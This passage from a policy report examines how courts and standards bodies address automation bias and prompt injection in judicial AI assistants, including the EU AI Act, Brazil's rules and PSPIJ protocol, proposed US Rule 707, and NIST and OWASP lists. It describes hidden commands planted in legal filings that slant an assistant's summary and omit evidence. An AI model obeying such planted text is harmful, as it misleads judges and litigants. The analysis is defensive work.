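Article 14 requires, among other things, that high-risk systems be provided to users in a way that enables them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias the Act names. The Commission included it in its April 2021 draft with little explanation. The European Parliament gave more detail in its own opinion, where it referred to experiments, warned that people could miss chances to practise their skills, and called for safety by design as well as training.

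Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between who bears this duty and what causes the bias. The supplier must enable awareness, but the over-reliance happens in the court or hospital that uses the system. The supplier can improve the interface but has no control over causes such as a judge's caseload.

Their other objection is that automation bias would be hard to prove. Suppose the worker in the overtime case loses and later discovers that the timeline left out the supervisor's email. He would have to show that the judge deferred to the timeline, rather than reading the email and finding it unimportant. He would also have to show what she would have decided without the bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier think may sometimes be impossible. A biopsy may settle whether a diagnosis was right, but many legal decisions have no agreed answer to compare them with.

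A regulator could reply that it doesn't need to prove any of this about a particular judge, because the duty concerns how the supplier designed and delivered the system. An inspector can examine the screens, instructions and test results. Tests with planted errors also have known answers, which real cases lack. If staff accept 48 of 200 planted errors with one version of the screen and 24 of 200 with another, the first version is probably worse, even though nobody can say why a particular clerk accepted a particular error.

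This reply works only if somebody requires such a test. Under the present wording, a supplier could put a notice about automation bias on the opening screen and claim to have enabled awareness. The trained physicians did worse with flawed advice, which suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

The detail could come from *harmonised standards*, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to accompany the Act. A supplier that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the law. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias and how people work with AI. A standard that required tests with planted errors would go further and give regulators something to measure. The postponement leaves time to write one.

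The Omnibus relaxed a related duty that already applies to ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk tools. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) says this means documenting training without certifying that any individual is competent. A court can therefore meet the duty by running a course, even if its clerks catch no more errors afterwards.

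### Brazil's rules and its screening prompt

Brazil's courts work under binding rules on AI. The National Council of Justice's Resolution 615/2025, which replaced rules from 2020, requires effective human supervision, security measures and audit trails. Article 10 bans courts from developing or using tools whose results nobody can review, or that make the user absolutely dependent on a proposed result with no way to change it. It also bans tools that rank people by personality or social situation to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. A court that finds it has such a tool must stop using it and record the reasons in a national register.

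The ban on dependence directly addresses over-reliance, but a supplier can satisfy it easily because the ban doesn't apply to a tool whose drafts the judge can edit, even if she never edits one.

The resolution governs the courts, while the technical notes of 2026 mainly concern attacks on them by outsiders. In its May note, CIJMG argues that existing law covers hidden prompts. A judge can treat them as bad-faith litigation or as an affront to the dignity of justice, and in serious cases they may amount to the crime of procedural fraud. CIJMG distinguishes this deliberate conduct from the careless use of fabricated citations, which judges can also penalise.

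The criminal charge looks the least certain. The offence is artificially altering the state of a place, thing or person while a civil or administrative case is pending, in order to mislead a judge or court expert. CIJMG reasons that hidden commands alter a document in this way. But a lawyer who hides a command in the document that opens a case, as the lawyers in Parauapebas did, writes it before any case is pending.

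CIJMG also advises judges to give assistants only narrow tasks, such as extracting information or summarising, and never to let them weigh evidence or decide the merits. This limits what a hidden command can influence. The advice is sensible, but the supervisor's email disappeared from a summary, which is also a narrow task.

The Federal Regional Court of the 5th Region wrote a more detailed defence, a security protocol called PSPIJ. It is a prompt that a judge or clerk pastes in at the start of each session with an assistant. Acre's state court adopted PSPIJ in CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), which summarises the protocol's 11 directives.

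If a clerk in the overtime case used it, the assistant would treat only her direct messages as instructions and everything in the employer's files as data. It would search the files for common attack phrases, hidden commands, false claims of authority, requests to send data elsewhere and invisible characters. If it found a mild sign of an attack, it would give a warning, and if the sign was serious, it would withhold its draft until the clerk expressly told it to continue.

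Before handing over any result, the assistant would compare it with the task the clerk had set and reread it as an outside auditor might. Only the clerk could switch the protocol off, using a set phrase, so nothing in the files could disable it. If the files seemed to call for something she hadn't asked for, the assistant would have to ask her.

Withholding a draft is better than having the assistant write the party's condemnation, as CIJMG's sample prompt does. Comparing the summary with the original task is also useful because it might show that something diverted the summary, even if the search missed the command. But the model may not follow the protocol, as with any defensive prompt. The assistant may also still be influenced by the sentence that distorted the summary when it rereads it.

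In the contract experiments, large models given written screening instructions detected most planted clauses, which is some evidence that such instructions work. But those models only screened the text, without also having to summarise it. A court could copy that arrangement by having a separate model screen the files first. It could also build the instructions into its own software, so that protection doesn't depend on a clerk remembering to paste them in.

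### Guidance for judges and duties on lawyers

Most other guidance for judges is advisory. The October 2025 version of the guidance for England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for what they issue in their own name. It accepts AI for summarising text but advises judges to check the summary. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis and warns judges about white text in documents. In the United States, the federal courts' administrative office circulated interim guidance in July 2025 that allows judges to use AI, cautions them against delegating decisions to it, and tells them to verify its output. Individual courts can set their own policies. Irish courts, unlike English ones, will also have to comply with the AI Act.

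UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals call for human oversight and secure systems. The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter is not binding, but it would give litigants more rights than most guidance does. Under its principle of user control, a court should tell litigants clearly if AI has processed their case beforehand, and they should be able to object and have a court hear the case directly. Few judges in the Brazilian survey systematically disclosed their use of AI, so following this principle would change practice a good deal.

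Lawyers face firmer duties, at least for what they file. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A Texas ethics opinion of February 2025 applies existing professional rules to lawyers' use of generative AI, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) extends this approach to the experts lawyers hire. In Brazil, the national bar recommends that lawyers review everything an AI tool generates. According to CIJMG, the bar's Goiás branch lets a lawyer who filed false AI material avoid disciplinary proceedings by formally retracting it and completing training.

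US rule-makers have also considered a special certificate for filings prepared with AI. The papers for a meeting of the federal civil rules committee on 21 October 2026 recommended against one, because Rule 11 already gives courts the tools they need. Judge Leonie Brinkema similarly said in June that her division in Alexandria, Virginia, planned no standing orders on AI, but that lawyers who cite non-existent cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*.

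That seems right for fabricated citations, because a lawyer who ignores what her signature already certifies would probably ignore a second certificate too. But a duty to verify one's own filing does little when an opponent's document misleads one's AI assistant. A solicitor who relies on a slanted summary of the other side's disclosure may file nothing false but fail to mention a relevant email. A general duty of competence might require her to check the summary, but her client could complain only after discovering the omission.

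### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

AI output can also enter a case as evidence. Suppose the employer has an AI tool analyse all the time sheets and presents the result through a payroll clerk who only ran the tool. If an expert presented it, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require proof that the method was reliable. The clerk gives no expert opinion, so that rule does not clearly apply. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert.

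The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the text in May 2026. Under the new draft, the employer would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The employer would also have to warn the worker early enough to give him a fair chance to respond.

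The draft note accompanying the rule suggests that judges consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, what records it keeps, and whether someone could reproduce the output. Under the note, judges should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless studies show a low error rate. Measured errors are a better test than explanations, because a model can easily produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. The committee also worries that nobody can cross-examine a machine, and suggests telling jurors not to assume that its output is reliable.

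None of this is in force. The committee published the first version of the rule for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses. Some said there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the committee above it left the rule for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

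Expert panels discussed proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 again on 15 October. Baker Botts reports that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The revised draft makes this distinction difficult because its definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which could include a fairly simple forecasting program. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

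The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party who calls a recording fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to prove that the recording is more likely than not authentic. The committee has seen little need for the rule so far, since only 15 of 931 judges in a survey reported a deepfake challenge.

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not govern the judge's own assistant. It covers what a party offers as evidence at trial, and a timeline the judge requests for her own use is not evidence. The employer could keep its AI analysis out of the trial record, put the conclusions in a brief, and leave the judge's assistant to repeat them.

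### Security standards that include people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that build, buy or test AI. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists 12 risks. One of them, human-AI configuration, includes automation bias, over-reliance and aversion to algorithms. Prompt injection comes under another, information security. An organisation can use the profile to examine both risks, but it has to connect them itself, because a hidden sentence in an exhibit does harm only if the assistant follows it and a person then believes the result.

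NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is narrower. Its March 2025 edition classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It covers instructions planted in material that a model will read, and treats corrupted output as a violation of the system's integrity. This describes well how the employer's hidden sentence produces a slanted timeline, but the taxonomy doesn't cover whether the judge accepts that timeline. In the formula for wrong decisions, it helps with m, the chance that an attack changes the output, but helps little with r, the chance that someone adopts the changed output.

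Software developers also use lists from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks common security weaknesses. Its first list for language model applications, from 2023, gave over-reliance its own entry. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and moves over-reliance into an entry on misinformation. Developers may find this more practical, because they can reduce false output more directly than they can change users' habits. But the heading now describes a fault in the model, so readers who only scan the headings may miss the fault in how people use it.

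In December 2025, however, OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its ninth entry is *human-agent trust exploitation*, in which an attacker uses the agent's fluency or apparent expertise to get a person to approve something harmful, perhaps by giving a plausible but false rationale. This comes very close to an attack on judgement. The recommended defences include explicit confirmation of risky actions and records that nobody can alter.

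Those defences suit an agent that asks someone to approve a payment. A judge already confirms an order by signing it, and another confirmation box would not help her notice the missing email. The court would do better to add its own test with deliberate omissions.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A court that buys an assistant can write them into the contract, and could require the supplier to share test results showing both whether the assistant follows hidden instructions and whether people accept the output when it does. A supplier that tested only the assistant could still truthfully advertise that it tests for prompt injection.

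### What AI developers promise

Companies that train the largest models have further duties in the EU. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps them show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and names four risks that their developers must always assess. One is *harmful manipulation*, described as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Judges and senior medical officials could count as such decision-makers.

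The code addresses large-scale harm, though, so a developer would not normally investigate one slanted judgment. It also focuses on models that are good at persuasion, deception and personal targeting, particularly over several exchanges, but a model does not need to be persuasive to leave one email out of a timeline.

Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that breach their duties under the Act.

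AI developers' safety frameworks treat manipulation differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework in 2023, but removed it from the tracked categories in April 2025 and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies had no threshold for manipulation, and Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

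OpenAI's choice is defensible in one respect. Its framework deals with severe harms that a company might prevent by withholding a model, and even a fairly weak model can slant a summary. Usage rules and monitoring may suit that problem better, although monitors can't easily recognise a slanted summary, because an instruction to leave out a topic is often legitimate. The developers that signed the EU code must assess their most powerful models for harmful manipulation, whatever their own frameworks track.

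### Which steps each framework covers

"Partly" means that a framework addresses the step only in some cases or in general terms.

| Framework | Document | Assistant | Explanation | Human acceptance | Who must follow it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Fines, once national authorities are working |
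| AI Act, high-risk duties for court tools | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Suppliers and courts | From 2 December 2027; fines on courts depend on the country |
| Brazil's Resolution 615/2025 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Brazilian courts | Courts must withdraw banned tools |
| Brazilian technical notes and PSPIJ | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Advice to judges and staff | Judges can punish litigants under existing law |
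| Guidance for judges | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Judges, mostly as advice | Little beyond appeals and judicial discipline |
| Lawyers' duty to verify | No | No | No | Yes, for their own filings | Lawyers | Court sanctions and professional discipline |
| Proposed US Rule 707 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Parties who offer AI output as evidence | Not in force; judges would exclude the evidence |
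| NIST Generative AI Profile | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Voluntary | None unless a contract or law requires it |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Yes | Yes | No | No | Voluntary | None unless a contract or law requires it |
| OWASP list for language models | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Voluntary | None unless a contract or law requires it |
| OWASP list for agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary | None unless a contract or law requires it |
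| EU code of practice | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Developers that sign | The Commission can fine breaches of the underlying Act |
| Developers' own frameworks | No | Some track manipulation | No | No | The company that wrote each one | Mostly the company itself |
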